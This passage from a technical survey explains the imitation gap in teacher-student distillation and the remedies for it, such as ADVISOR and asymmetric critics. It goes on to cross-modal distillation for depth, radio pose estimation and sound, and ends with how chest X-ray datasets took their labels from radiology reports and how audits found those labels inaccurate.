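| Student that imitates the teacher | (N − i)² + N | 91 |

Weihs and colleagues use the term "imitation gap" for the difference between the teacher's policy and the policy its student learns. Some of the gap is unavoidable, since no student with this view can average 10 steps. The student could have avoided the rest, the difference between 19 and 91 steps, with the information it had.

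The student flips the coin repeatedly when its training data come from its own wandering or from random situations. If it instead learns from recordings of the teacher, a first step to the right is always followed by more steps to the right, so a student with memory would flip the coin once and keep going. This is nearly the sensible policy, but half the time the student would arrive at an empty end of the corridor, a situation that appears in none of the recordings.

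In a two-dimensional version, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher and the student could see. Students came close to the best possible result when their teacher saw exactly as far as they did, and did much worse when the teacher saw even slightly further. The students with the widest gap between their view and the teacher's did not always do worst.

The imitation gap can lower a student's reward as well as slow its learning. In another of their tasks, an agent faces four doors. The first opens with a fixed ten-symbol code and gives a reward of 1. The other three are unlocked. One gives 2 and the other two give −2 each, and their order changes every time. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it. A student that imitates the teacher opens one of the unlocked doors at random, for an average reward of −0.67, although it could get 1 by learning the code. In the experiment,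 imitation scored −0.59. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning can do worse than reinforcement learning without a teacher, because the student must first unlearn the habit of opening unlocked doors.

Language models that handle images can similarly learn to look at them less closely. In *Look Before You LEAP* (2026), the teacher is a frozen copy of the student that receives only the relevant part of an image, while the student receives the whole image and can use tools to zoom in. Distilling this teacher into Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, made the student use its tools less. The teacher's answers show what to reply once the right part is in view, but not when or where to zoom in.

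### Measuring what the student cannot know

In the lighthouse the student knows nothing about the goal until an end comes into view. Real cases are less extreme, and Song and colleagues have a measure for them. Take everything the student has seen and done up to step h, and work out how probable each possible true state is. This list of probabilities is the belief, b. The decodability error is the average amount by which its largest entry falls short of 1:

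ε(h) = average of [1 − max b(s)], with the maximum taken over all states s.

Images that always settle the state give an error of 0. In the lighthouse, with two equally likely goals, the error is 0.5.

Now take a student that imitates as well as its view allows. At each step it draws a state at random from its belief and does what the teacher would do in that state, which in the lighthouse amounts to flipping the coin. Let J be a policy's average total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For an attempt of H steps, Song and colleagues prove that

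J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ 2 × [ε(1) + ε(2) + … + ε(H)].

In words, the student falls short of the teacher by at most twice the sum of its decodability errors.

The student can depart from the teacher's behaviour only when the state it draws is not the true one. Given what the student knows, the true state is also a draw from the same belief b. Two independent draws from b disagree with probability 1 − Σ b(s)². If the largest probability in b is m, this is at most 1 − m², which equals (1 − m)(1 + m) and so cannot exceed 2(1 − m). Summing this bound over the steps limits the chance that the student ever departs from the teacher, and a departure adds at most 1 to the student's loss.

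A real student has an imperfect network and may see only the last few images, so it works from an approximate belief b̃. The bound then has a second term, the sum over all steps of the average of Σ |b(s) − b̃(s)|.

The bound is useful only when the uncertainty is small. With an error of 0.001 at each of 100 steps, it limits the loss to 0.2. With an error of 0.01, the limit is 2, which is more than the largest possible loss.

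### Why random motion hurts distillation

Whether uncertainty builds up depends on how the state changes. Song and colleagues analyse a sensor that normally identifies the state but, with probability δ at each step, may give any reading. If each state and action lead to exactly one next state, the student can use earlier good readings to work out the current state, even when the latest reading is bad. The decodability error shrinks exponentially as readings accumulate. A student with enough memory loses at most an amount proportional to δ, however long the attempt lasts.

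If the state is redrawn at random at every step, old readings give no information about the present, and every bad reading causes a new error. Song and colleagues construct such a case, in which no student can match the teacher's behaviour, however much it remembers. The mismatch grows in proportion to δ × H until it reaches a ceiling.

Reinforcement learning directly on the images avoids this problem because it doesn't have to match the teacher. It can pick the action with the best average result over all the states that are still possible, even if the teacher wouldn't choose that action in any of them. In this model, it also benefits from a longer memory. Keeping only the most recent images introduces an error, and if δ is below one-eighth, each additional image multiplies the upper limit on that error by √(8δ). For δ = 0.01, each additional image cuts the limit to 28 per cent of its previous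 value.

Song and colleagues compared the two approaches on three simulated bodies: a walker that has to run, and a dog and a humanoid that have to walk. The teachers received the true state, while the students normally received the last three images. To see what the images left out, they trained a network to reconstruct the state from them. It recovered joint angles well but limb rotation speeds poorly, and a body needs both to keep its balance. The error was 0.006 for the angle of the left elbow and 0.82 for the rotation speed of the left ankle, on a scale where always guessing the average scores about 1. Song and colleagues acknowledge that some of the error may come from the network rather than the images.

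When the motion had no randomness, distillation with DAgger achieved the best final performance on all three bodies and trained faster than reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning performed comparably only on the walker, the easiest of the three, and its errors grew markedly as the researchers lengthened the attempts from 50 to 450 steps.

The researchers then added random noise to every motor command of the dog and the humanoid. As they increased the noise's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.3, reinforcement learning's advantage over DAgger generally grew. Giving the students more images did not help distillation, but it sometimes helped reinforcement learning, though training took longer.

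These results fit the theory's main prediction but give weaker support to its explanation of why reinforcement learning succeeds. Song and colleagues estimated how much is lost by relying on a short memory for each body. The estimated loss was largest for the dog, yet that was where reinforcement learning came closest to the best achievable result. Adding motor noise hardly changed the estimate for the humanoid. The noise was artificial, and real motors and floors may be unpredictable in other ways.

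### Experts that leave a margin

Song and colleagues found that a robot with noisy motors can learn better from a teacher trained with more noise than the robot has. They trained teachers under five levels of motor noise, from 0.1 to 0.5, and distilled each into students whose motors had noise of 0.2. Some of the teachers trained with more than 0.2 produced better students than the teacher trained with 0.2, by a substantial amount for the humanoid and a modest one for the dog.

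A likely explanation is that uncertainty about the state matters only if it changes the action. An expert that never stumbles can cut a corner with a centimetre to spare, but the right step then depends on its exact position, which a student cannot read from an image. An expert that trained while stumbling keeps well clear of the corner, where the same step is right from any nearby position, so the student does not need to know exactly where it is.

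Song and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the action-prediction error, which is 1 minus the average probability of the teacher's most likely action given the student's belief. It can replace the decodability error in the bound. In the experiments, teachers whose actions were easier to predict generally produced better students.

Training the teacher with noise does not always help. With too much noise, no action leaves a safe margin, and the teacher's choices may again vary sharply between neighbouring states. When the student's motors had no noise, the best students came from the teacher trained without noise. No amount of noise would help in the lighthouse example, because the two possible states call for opposite actions.

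### What the remedies require

A student cannot learn to search from a teacher that never searches. Every remedy therefore adds another source of guidance or changes the teacher.

Weihs and colleagues add a reward and let the student switch. Their method, ADVISOR, trains an auxiliary network solely to imitate the teacher from the student's view. Where the auxiliary network reproduces the teacher's action, the student imitates, and where it can't, the student learns mostly from reward. The weight on imitation in a given state is

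w = exp(−α × d),

where d is the distance between the teacher's action probabilities and the auxiliary network's, and α sets how sharply the method switches. In the middle of the lighthouse corridor the teacher is certain and the auxiliary network is split evenly, which makes d equal to ln 2. With α = 5, the weight on imitation drops to 1/32. Near an end of the corridor the two agree and the weight is 1.

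In the four-door task, ADVISOR scored 1, the maximum, while the best earlier combinations of imitation and reward stayed below zero. The learner was unlikely to find a ten-symbol code by chance, so the teacher's labels presumably helped it learn the code, which never changes. In a more realistic task, navigating to a given point in scanned buildings, ADVISOR succeeded 88 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for reinforcement learning and 77 per cent for imitation. When the task was to find a named object, it learned faster than reinforcement learning but finished slightly behind, at 29.9 per cent against 31.6.

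Robot builders more often blend imitation and reinforcement learning on a fixed schedule. DoorMan, the door-opening humanoid in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025), learns first by DAgger and then by reinforcement learning on a signal that records only success or failure. The humanoid in *Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) learns mainly by imitation at first, then spends the last 20,000 of its 28,000 training rounds with 90 per cent of the weight on reward. Such schedules make sense when imitation leaves the student near a good policy, which it does not do in the four-door example.

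For many tasks, nobody can write down a full reward, but it is easy to list a few things to avoid. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) trained simulated cars on recordings of human drivers and added a penalty for collisions and for leaving the road. When the cars' view was restricted to four metres in every direction, the penalty cut the share of drives that left the road from 7.2 to 4.3 per cent, but the share with a collision stayed at about 24 per cent. The cars learned to brake hard when something came into view, which human drivers seldom need to do because they see hazards earlier.

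The imitation gap explains only part of this improvement. The penalty also helped cars with an unrestricted view, reducing road departures from 7.8 to 6.7 per cent and collisions from 22.2 to 21.2 per cent. Grislain and colleagues point out that even these cars perceive the road differently from a human, who can hear a horn, for instance. But a penalty for crashing would probably improve any imitator. Without the penalty, cars with a six-metre view left the road less often than cars with an unrestricted view, so a wider gap between the car's view and the human's did not always do more harm.

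Another approach keeps the privileged information but no longer has the teacher choose actions. Many reinforcement-learning methods train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward will follow. Only the actor runs on the finished robot, so the critic can use information that is available only in simulation. In an asymmetric actor-critic, which Pinto and colleagues introduced for image-based robots in 2017, the critic receives the simulator's true state while the actor receives images.

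This avoids the coin flip because the critic evaluates the student's own behaviour. In the lighthouse with N = 10 and i = 1, a student that walks steadily to the right needs 10 steps if the goal is on that side and 28 if it isn't. A critic that knows the goal's position can predict both. Their average is 19, compared with 91 for coin flipping, so training favours the steady walk. Averaging over hidden states does no harm here because the student should be improving its average result. The critic must also know what the student remembers, because the number of remaining steps depends on whether the student has already checked the other end. Song and colleagues regard such methods as necessary where the student must gather information, but more computationally demanding than distillation.

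*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) uses no reward signal for learning. In its main example, one door hides gold, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a reward of −100. Listening at the doors has a reward of −1. The expert knows where the tiger is, so it never listens. An imitator opens a door at random and gets −45 on average, ignoring a small discount for delay. If listening always reveals the tiger, an agent that listens once and then opens the door with the gold gets 9.

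Vuorio and colleagues' method first infers the expert's goal from the demonstrations. Because the expert never listens, the demonstrations can't show how much reward listening should carry, so the designers must estimate it as a fraction k of the highest reward. The agent then works out the best plan given the probability of each hidden situation. At k = 1, listening earns as much as the highest reward, and the agent listens forever. As k falls, it listens less and meets the tiger more often. A range of intermediate values worked well, including in a larger maze that the agent saw as an image. The agent also needs a simulator and a list of the situations in which it may explore, and in the experiments the researchers gave it the exact rule for updating its beliefs.

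Another option is to hide information from the teacher. *RAIL* (2026) learns a representation that contains only the information available to both teacher and student, and trains the teacher on that. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) likewise hides information the student lacks, such as the location of the goal. A teacher that doesn't know where the goal is has to search for it, and its student can copy the search. In a maze experiment by Grislain and colleagues, an imitator with a narrow view failed when it copied an expert that always knew where the goal was, but quickly learned the best policy from an expert with the same narrow view. The drawback is that the teacher loses some of the information that made it quick to train.

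| Remedy | Reward | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Switching between imitation and reward (Weihs and colleagues) | for the whole task | a teacher for the situations the student meets |
| Imitation plus penalties (Grislain and colleagues) | only for things to avoid | demonstrations and a simulator |
| Critic that sees the state | for the whole task | the true state during training, but no teacher |
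| Bayesian exploration (Vuorio and colleagues) | none | demonstrations, a simulator, the odds of each hidden situation, and where and at what cost to explore |
| Teacher limited to shared information (*RAIL*) | for training the teacher | a representation common to both views |

Some researchers now drop the teacher. *One Phase Is Enough* (2026) trains the camera policy directly by reinforcement learning, which faster simulators and ready-made image networks have made more practical. It argues against distillation on the grounds that a strong teacher does not guarantee an equally capable student.

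### Missing information and unfamiliar images

A student trained on rendered images faces a separate difficulty in sim-to-real transfer, the move from simulation to a real robot, because real light, surfaces and lenses differ from simulated ones. A photograph of a door may contain all the information the student needs but look unlike any image it was trained on. The student then fails to recognise the situation, even though the teacher's label is still right for what the photograph shows.

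The usual remedy is to vary the simulated scenes. *PIVOT* (2026), in which two humanoid robots carry an object together through narrow corridors, randomly varies appearance, lighting and sensor calibration while the teacher labels the student's situations. The student learns to ignore such differences because the labels don't depend on them. Better sensing can also help. *Counterfactual Video Generation*, whose humanoid relies on depth measurements, reports that a stronger method of estimating depth from a pair of cameras substantially reduced the difference between simulated and real input.

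Transfer of this kind can work well. In *VIRAL* (2025), a student trained on rendered colour images controlled a real humanoid without any further training. The robot walked, grasped objects and put them down over long sequences, with a success rate close to that of an expert operating it remotely. The Go2 doesn't test this kind of transfer, because it used no images and got its position from a motion-capture system in the room.

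Testing the student in the simulator helps to tell the two problems apart. If the student matches the teacher on new rendered images but fails on the real robot, missing information is unlikely to be the cause, and the first things to check are the images and the simulated physics. If it already falls short in the simulator, more varied lighting won't add the information missing from its view. *PIVOT* treats the problems separately for this reason. Its teacher is given the exact clearance between the robots and the corridor walls, which the student can only estimate. After imitating the teacher, the student therefore learns from its own attempts in simulation, and may learn to slow down before a turn.

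## Camera labels for depth, sound and radio models

In a simulator, every camera image comes with the true state of the scene, so a label made from the state also fits the image. In the real world, a camera and another sensor can record the same moment, which gives paired data. A vision network labels each camera image, and a second network learns to predict that label from the other sensor's recording. Researchers call this cross-modal distillation, where a modality is a kind of input such as sound or depth. It removes the need to label the second sensor's data by hand, which people often can't do.

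### From colour images to depth

A depth image stores the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel. In 2015 most labelled collections of depth images held a few thousand examples, while ImageNet held over a million labelled colour photographs. Unlabelled pairs of colour and depth images were plentiful, because devices such as Microsoft's Kinect record both together. Gupta, Hoffman and Malik (2015), in *Cross Modal Distillation for Supervision Transfer*, used such pairs to train a depth network with a colour network as its teacher.

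The student did not copy the teacher's final answers, such as "chair". It copied the teacher's features, the numbers computed in an intermediate layer, many of which respond to parts of objects. If φ(C) stands for the teacher's features on colour image C and ψ(D) for the student's features on the matching depth image D, training minimises

sum over all pairs of ‖t(ψ(D)) − φ(C)‖²,

where t is a small adapter that allows the two networks to differ in size. Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation*, point out that final outputs depend on a fixed list of classes, while intermediate features also give the student information about the steps that lead to the answer. Because the error is squared, the student learns the average of any feature that depth doesn't determine. The colour of a cushion is lost, but its shape can survive.

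Gupta and colleagues then trained the depth network to find 19 kinds of indoor object, using the few labelled depth images available. They scored it by mean average precision, which is higher when a network finds more objects with fewer false alarms, up to a maximum of 100. A network starting from random weights scored 22.7, one starting from a copy of the colour network's weights scored 25.1, and one that had first learned from the teacher scored 29.7. A stronger teacher raised the score to 33.6. On the final test set, the method raised the best score for depth alone from 34.2 to 41.7, and for depth and colour together from 46.2 to 49.1.

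The result depended on which layer's features were copied. The first layer gave 24.4, the middle layers about 30, and the last hidden layer 27.7. Early layers respond to patterns specific to colour images, which may have no counterpart in depth images. Gupta and colleagues attribute the last hidden layer's lower result to having too few pairs.

In a further test, they used no depth labels. They trained a detector on colour photographs, then replaced its lower half with a depth network that had learned to produce the same intermediate features. On seven kinds of object, this hybrid scored 30.4 on depth images, close to the original detector's 33.0 on colour images. It was better than the original at finding beds (59.4 against 51.6) and worse at finding toilets (43.8 against 57.5). A depth detector trained on labels from the same dataset reached 45.0, so the hybrid used only part of the information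 available in depth images.

The method also worked for optical flow, which records how each pixel moves between two video frames. In detecting actions such as running and clapping, it raised the score from 31.7 to 35.7. Pre-training with labelled video gave a score of 38.4.

### Finding people behind walls by radio

A person can label depth images because they look enough like photographs, but radio reflections are too unlike photographs for that. RF-Pose, a system built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, sends out a radio signal a thousand times weaker than Wi-Fi and records the reflections as two heatmaps, one horizontal and one vertical. In *Through-Wall Human Pose Estimation Using Radio Signals*, Zhao, Li and colleagues attached a webcam to the radio and used OpenPose, an existing vision system, as the teacher.

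For each video frame, OpenPose produces 14 maps, one for each of 14 body points such as the neck or a knee. Each pixel in a map holds the system's confidence that the point is there. The student learns to produce the same maps from the radio heatmaps, and its loss is the binary cross-entropy between the two sets of maps, summed over all pixels. The student receives 100 radio frames (3.3 seconds) at a time because a single frame can miss parts of the body. At these wavelengths the human body reflects like a mirror, so an arm at the wrong angle reflects the signal away from the sensor and doesn't appear in that frame. The student's average precision was 62.4 with 100 frames of input and 30.8 with six.

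The researchers recorded more than 50 hours in 50 places around their campus and tested RF-Pose in places it had not trained on. When people were in the webcam's view, RF-Pose scored 62.4 and its teacher scored 68.8. When people stood behind a wall, the teacher failed completely and RF-Pose still scored 58.1. To check these hidden poses, the researchers set up eight more cameras on the far side of the wall, reconstructed each pose in three dimensions and projected it into the webcam's view.

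RF-Pose could estimate poses through walls because a wall weakens the radio signal but preserves its structure. The camera had to see people only during training, when the student learned how echoes correspond to poses. The same correspondence holds for people behind a wall. The network's convolutions also helped. They apply the same pattern detectors everywhere in the heatmap, so a body beyond the wall activates the same detectors as a body in front of it.

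Zhao and colleagues used all their through-wall recordings only for testing. If they had trained on them with the webcam's labels, the teacher would have marked each hidden person as absent, and the student would probably have learned to ignore echoes from behind walls.

The skeletons from behind the wall were detailed enough to usually tell people apart by their walk. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise 100 people from the gait in their radio skeletons, and accuracy was about the same through a wall (84.4 per cent) as in plain view (83.4 per cent).

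RF-Pose avoided some of the mistakes made by its teacher, OpenPose, which sometimes draws a skeleton on a poster or on a reflection in a window. Under a loose standard for correct poses, RF-Pose scored 93.3 and OpenPose 77.8, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to RF-Pose's fewer false alarms. A learner can copy an error only if its own input shows when the error will occur. A poster sends back no body-shaped echo, so a wall with a poster looks much like any other wall in the student's input, and the average label for such walls is close to "no person". But in the robot-hand example, the reward model's input did show when the raters would be fooled.

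RF-Pose lost its lead under a stricter standard, scoring 70.7 to OpenPose's 72.6. Its radio resolves distance only to about 10 centimetres and direction to 15 degrees. RF-Pose located heads and hips slightly better than OpenPose, but it was considerably worse at locating wrists and ankles, which reflect less of the signal. It also failed when metal furniture blocked the signal or people stood too close together.

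### Better teachers without better students

A more accurate teacher produced a better student for Gupta and colleagues, but Xue, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Modality Focusing Hypothesis*, found cases where it didn't. In each case, they compared a teacher that had only the student's view with one that also had a second view. Each student learned from both the true labels and its teacher's outputs.

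The first case uses AV-MNIST, a dataset that pairs degraded images of handwritten digits with noisy recordings of spoken digits. The student identifies the digit from the recording. The second case uses NYU Depth V2, the collection of indoor scenes that Gupta and colleagues also used. The student assigns each pixel of a colour image to an object class, and the score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. Xue and colleagues ran this test with two network designs.

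| Student | Score without a teacher | Teacher with the same view → its student | Teacher with both views → its student |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-MNIST, sound | 68.36 | 84.57 → 70.10 | 91.61 → 69.73 |
| NYU, colour, first design | 46.36 | 46.36 → 48.00 | 51.00 → 47.78 |
| NYU, colour, second design | 45.69 | 45.69 → 46.23 | 51.14 → 46.70 |

The differences between students are small. On AV-MNIST the gap of 0.37 points is smaller than the standard deviations across repeated runs (0.50 and 0.73), and in the second NYU design the student of the teacher with both views did slightly better. The table therefore shows that several points of extra accuracy in the teacher can make almost no difference to the student, but it doesn't show that a second view makes a teacher worse.

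This is because AV-MNIST pairs each image at random with a recording of the same digit. A teacher's output is normally more informative than a plain label because it also gives probabilities for other digits, such as a 30 per cent chance that a badly written 4 is a 9. But the handwriting of that 4 is unrelated to the voice in the recording. Averaged over all the images that could accompany a given recording, the probabilities that come from handwriting depend only on the digit, which the true label already gives the student.

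### The share of features in both views

Xue and colleagues propose that transfer depends on how much of the relevant information both views contain. They call a feature decisive if it helps determine the label. Let d₀ be the number of decisive features present in both views, d_a the number found only in the teacher's view and d_b the number found only in the student's. The shared fraction is

γ = d₀ / (d₀ + d_a + d_b).

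If each view has ten decisive features and four appear in both, there are 16 in all and γ, the shared fraction, is 0.25. The modality focusing hypothesis is that the student does better when shared features make up a larger fraction of what the teacher uses. Xue and colleagues illustrate it with a video of a guitarist whose soundtrack also contains a violin played off camera. A teacher that takes the soundtrack as input can help a student that takes the picture to recognise the guitar, but its evidence for the violin is no use to that student.

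They tested the idea on artificial data, where they could set γ. Each example was a list of random numbers, and its label depended on whether a weighted sum of the decisive numbers was positive. Teacher and student were simple linear classifiers, trained on 200 examples. As γ rose from 0 to 1, the teacher's accuracy hardly changed, but the student's gain over training alone rose from zero to 2.1 points. When they instead added decisive features available only to the teacher, the teacher improved and the student got slightly worse.

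They also trained a second teacher that received only the shared decisive features. It was much less accurate than the full teacher, yet its students did better (all figures are percentages correct):

| γ in the data | Student alone | Full teacher → its student | Shared-only teacher → its student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 59.3 | 89.7 → 59.5 | 64.8 → 61.0 |
| 0.50 | 67.6 | 89.6 → 67.9 | 73.4 → 70.3 |
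| 0.75 | 76.5 | 89.7 → 76.5 | 79.4 → 77.7 |

This is the clearest evidence for the hypothesis, and it matches the finding from simulator experts that hiding information from the teacher could help the student. But the gains are modest, between one and three points.

Nobody can count the decisive features in real recordings, so Xue and colleagues changed the teacher in ways that should raise or lower the fraction that is shared. For NYU, they trained one network to label both depth and colour images with the same weights, which should push it towards features that both contain. It was about as accurate as an ordinary depth teacher (37.5 against 37.3), but its colour student scored 47.9 instead of 46.9. For VGGSound, a collection of video clips of events that make a sound, they ranked the teacher's features by how much they seemed to be shared and switched some off. A video student scored 38.8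 with ordinary distillation from a sound teacher. Switching off the least shared features raised this to 39.8, switching off random ones lowered it to 36.0, and switching off the most shared ones lowered it to 28.7. Random removal is the baseline here, because any teacher gets worse when it loses features.

The hypothesis is harder to apply to a new pair of sensors because it gives no way to measure γ, the shared fraction, in advance. In AV-MNIST, for example, both views contain the digit, which is the entire label, yet Xue and colleagues assume that γ is small.

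### What the linear theorem proves

Xue and colleagues support the hypothesis with a theorem about linear classifiers and two classes. One can describe either view by a table that lists how similar each training example is to every other. The theorem assumes that the two views' tables differ by at most (1 − γ)ε, for some constant ε. The student's total imitation loss on n examples after unlimited training is then at most

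n × (x − 1 − ln x), where x = ε\* / (1 − exp(−ε\*)),

and ε\* is (1 − γ)ε multiplied by a constant that depends on the scale of the data. When ε\* is small, the bound is close to n × ε\*² / 8, so halving the unshared fraction cuts it to a quarter. At γ = 1 it is zero.

Xue and colleagues call their theorem primitive, and it is weaker support than it may seem. It assumes how γ relates to the similarity of the two tables, rather than deriving that similarity from the number of shared features. It also covers only the loss on the training examples, so a student could meet the bound and do badly on new ones. A low imitation loss means only that the student agrees with the teacher, which may be wrong. The theorem also applies to students that learn from the teacher alone, whereas those in the experiments usually learned from true labels too.

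Their general model also assumes that each view alone is enough to determine the label. The artificial data break this assumption whenever the student's view lacks a decisive feature, and data from many real sensors break it too.

### Later explanations and methods

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Non-target Divergence Hypothesis*, object that distillation can fail even when the views line up well, and that nobody has defined shared features precisely enough to find them. They look instead at how the teacher and student divide probability among the wrong answers. Suppose both give a patch of road an 80 per cent chance of being road, but the teacher gives 15 per cent to pavement and 5 to grass, while the student does the reverse. They agree on the right answer and disagree about the rest. If p is the teacher's probability for the right answer, the usual measure of disagreement splits into

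disagreement on right versus wrong + (1 − p) × disagreement among the wrong answers.

Chen and colleagues argue that the second part determines whether distillation works when the two networks have equal capacity and the two views allow equal accuracy. Unlike γ, the second part can be calculated from the networks' outputs, but only once there is a student to compare with the teacher. They replace the factor (1 − p) with 1, which gives a valid upper limit but overstates the second part when the teacher is confident. In the road example, the true factor is 0.2.

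Their experiments also leave room for doubt. On RAVDESS, recordings of actors expressing emotions, a video student scored 71.4 per cent without a teacher and 70.8 with a sound teacher. In one version of the test, removing the quarter of the teacher's features that caused the most disagreement among wrong answers raised the score to 81.7, but removing a random quarter raised it to 81.2. Removing the quarter that caused the least disagreement lowered it to 56.3. Ranking features by disagreement therefore does identify ones worth keeping, though random removal achieved most of the gain. The ranking mattered more when they removed half the features, scoring 83.0 against 77.7 for random removal.

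The two explanations are compatible, since evidence that only the teacher has may well be why it favours different wrong answers. Several newer methods address this disagreement directly. *Towards Robust Multimodal Learning in the Open World* (Huo, 2025) leaves out training examples on which teacher and student rank the classes too differently, and adjusts the teacher to the student. *MST-Distill* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains several teachers, filters their features to bring their answers closer to the student's, and uses a small network to choose a teacher for each example.

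Li and colleagues compared these and other methods on the same data. On a subset of VGGSound, their method raised the video student from 40.8 to 46.0 per cent and the sound student from 58.2 to 61.0. On AV-MNIST, the sound student scored 43.7 without a teacher, and no method raised it above 43.9. This fits the hypothesis of Xue and colleagues, since a video and its soundtrack come from one event while AV-MNIST's pairs share only a digit. However, on NYU, Li and colleagues' version of Xue and colleagues' feature filtering lowered the colour student's score from 14.5 to 12.8, although it raised the depth student's from 13.2 to 15.7. Li and colleagues used much weaker networks than those used in 2022, so their result doesn't refute the earlier one, but it does show that the filtering doesn't reliably help.

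*MIMORPHEUS* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the process by starting from a pose and generating the radar echo that it might have produced. Large collections of camera-based poses can then serve as labels for radar without any new recording. Adding generated echoes to measured ones cut the average error in locating body joints by 6.8 to 11.2 per cent for four radar models. One of these models had an error of 35.8 millimetres on measured echoes when trained on echoes generated from a collection of dance poses, compared with 41.2 millimetres when trained on measured data.

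The comparison is not quite equal, because the generator had itself trained on about 180,000 measured pairs, while the comparison model had about 66,000. The reference poses also come from a camera model, so the figures measure agreement with the camera and would not reveal its consistent mistakes. Adding generated data can also do harm, and it raised the comparison model's error to 107.4 millimetres when Zhang and colleagues left out the step that first matches poses with echoes.

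### Sensors that do not line up

All these methods assume that both halves of a pair show the same thing, but two sensors can't occupy the same spot, and their clocks never agree exactly. Zhang and colleagues align their radar and camera by having both locate a reflector, then match the recordings by computer timestamps. This work has to be repeated for each new radar or place.

Zhao and colleagues measured an average timing error of 7 milliseconds in RF-Pose and named it as one reason the system can't locate body points exactly. A hand moving at two metres per second travels 14 millimetres in that time. This distance is small compared with the radio's resolution of about 10 centimetres, so timing was probably the smaller problem for RF-Pose, but it would matter more for a sensor with finer resolution.

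Position causes a different kind of error, which is easiest to see with a laser scanner. The scanner measures the distance to thousands of points, and software can project each point into the camera's image to find its label. Chen and colleagues made the same projection for street scenes, but their laser points already had labels, and the purpose was to let one network design process both kinds of data. If the two sensors are a distance b apart, the same point appears shifted between their views by roughly

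f × b / Z pixels,

where Z is the point's distance and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With b = 0.3 metres and f = 700, the shift is 42 pixels at 5 metres and 7 pixels at 30 metres. Sliding one image over the other can't correct both, but the scanner has measured Z, so the software can calculate the right shift for each point.

Some points still get the wrong label because the scanner can see surfaces that are hidden from the camera. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the camera is 1.5 metres off the ground and the scanner is 0.3 metres above it. A box exactly as high as the camera stands 5 metres ahead, and a wall stands 20 metres ahead. The camera sees the wall only from 1.5 metres up, but the scanner looks down over the box and sees the wall from 0.6 metres up. The wall points between those heights project onto pixels that show the box, so the laser model learns to label a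 strip of wall 0.9 metres high "box". This happens even with perfect calibration. To prevent it, the software has to detect when nearer points land on the same pixels and discard the farther ones.

Such errors occur mostly at the edges of objects. Chen and colleagues found that their laser and camera networks disagreed most at edges, which they attribute to edges being hard to classify. They had aligned the data beforehand to study other differences between the views, but any small alignment errors that remained would show up in the same places.

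The effect of misalignment on a student depends on whether the error is constant. If the camera always lags by the same amount, or always sits 10 centimetres to the left, a flexible student can learn the offset. RF-Pose does something like this when it turns its heatmaps into poses from the webcam's viewpoint, and it would need retraining if someone moved the webcam. If the error varies between recordings, the same echo is paired with labels in slightly different places, and the student learns their average, a blurred patch around the true position.

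## Written reports as labels for chest X-rays

Most large collections of chest X-rays got their labels from reports that radiologists had written for the patients' doctors. Having experts label hundreds of thousands of images would cost too much, so the builders of these datasets ran text-processing software over the reports and attached the results to the images. ChestX-ray14 has 112,120 X-rays labelled this way, and CheXpert has 224,316. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes MIMIC-CXR, which has 377,110.

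CheXpert's software searches each report for words linked to 14 labels and applies rules to detect negation and doubt. It marks each label as positive, negative or uncertain, or leaves it blank if the radiologist did not mention the condition. Researchers training an image model usually count a blank as a negative.

The radiologist, as overseer, may have information the learner lacks and may leave out findings that both can see. Radiologists may know the patient's history and have earlier X-rays to compare, so the phrase "decreased pulmonary edema" can describe fluid in the lungs that nobody would diagnose from the current image alone. They may also write only that nothing has changed since the last X-ray, or not mention an enlarged heart on an intensive-care X-ray taken to check the position of a tube. According to *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026), some radiologists describe every normal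 and abnormal finding, while others list only the few abnormalities most likely to affect treatment.

### Checking the labels against the images

The documentation for ChestX-ray14 gave an expected label accuracy of more than 90 per cent, but this figure described how well the labels matched the written reports. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) checked the labels against the images, reviewing about 50 X-rays for each label. The review used a permissive rule that accepted any plausible sign of the condition and a stricter one closer to clinical practice.

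| Label | Correct, permissive rule | Correct, clinical rule | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 74% | 70% | 93% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | none |
| Normal | 76% | 62% | 87% |

The emphysema labels failed because the software misread the reports. In 86 per cent of cases the patient had subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin, not the lung disease of the same name. Better software could fix that, but not the problem with the pneumothorax labels, which look accurate. In 80 per cent of the correctly labelled cases, doctors had already inserted a chest drain, and often the X-ray showed no other sign of the condition. An image model can score well on such cases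 by detecting drains, which is little use for finding patients who still need one. Among X-rays without a drain, only 60 per cent of the labels were correct.

A test set with the same kind of labels would hide these faults, because a model that reproduces them would score well. The audit relied on only one reader, who looked at images of reduced quality. It mostly checked positive labels, so it couldn't measure how often reports omit a condition.

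Oakden-Rayner also audited MURA, a collection of 40,561 X-rays of arms and hands. Radiologists had marked each case normal or abnormal while reading it, so no software had to interpret their text. They marked 92 per cent of fractures as abnormal, but only 60 per cent of cases with degenerative joint disease. The dataset's creators suggested privately that many radiologists had taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age. MURA does not include patients' ages.

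### Radiologists reading reports and radiologists reading images

Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, measured the gap without using software to read the reports. They used 500 CheXpert studies with two sets of radiologist labels. Five radiologists labelled the images by majority vote, without seeing the reports or the patients' histories. Another radiologist labelled only the "Impression", the summary section of each report, without seeing the images.

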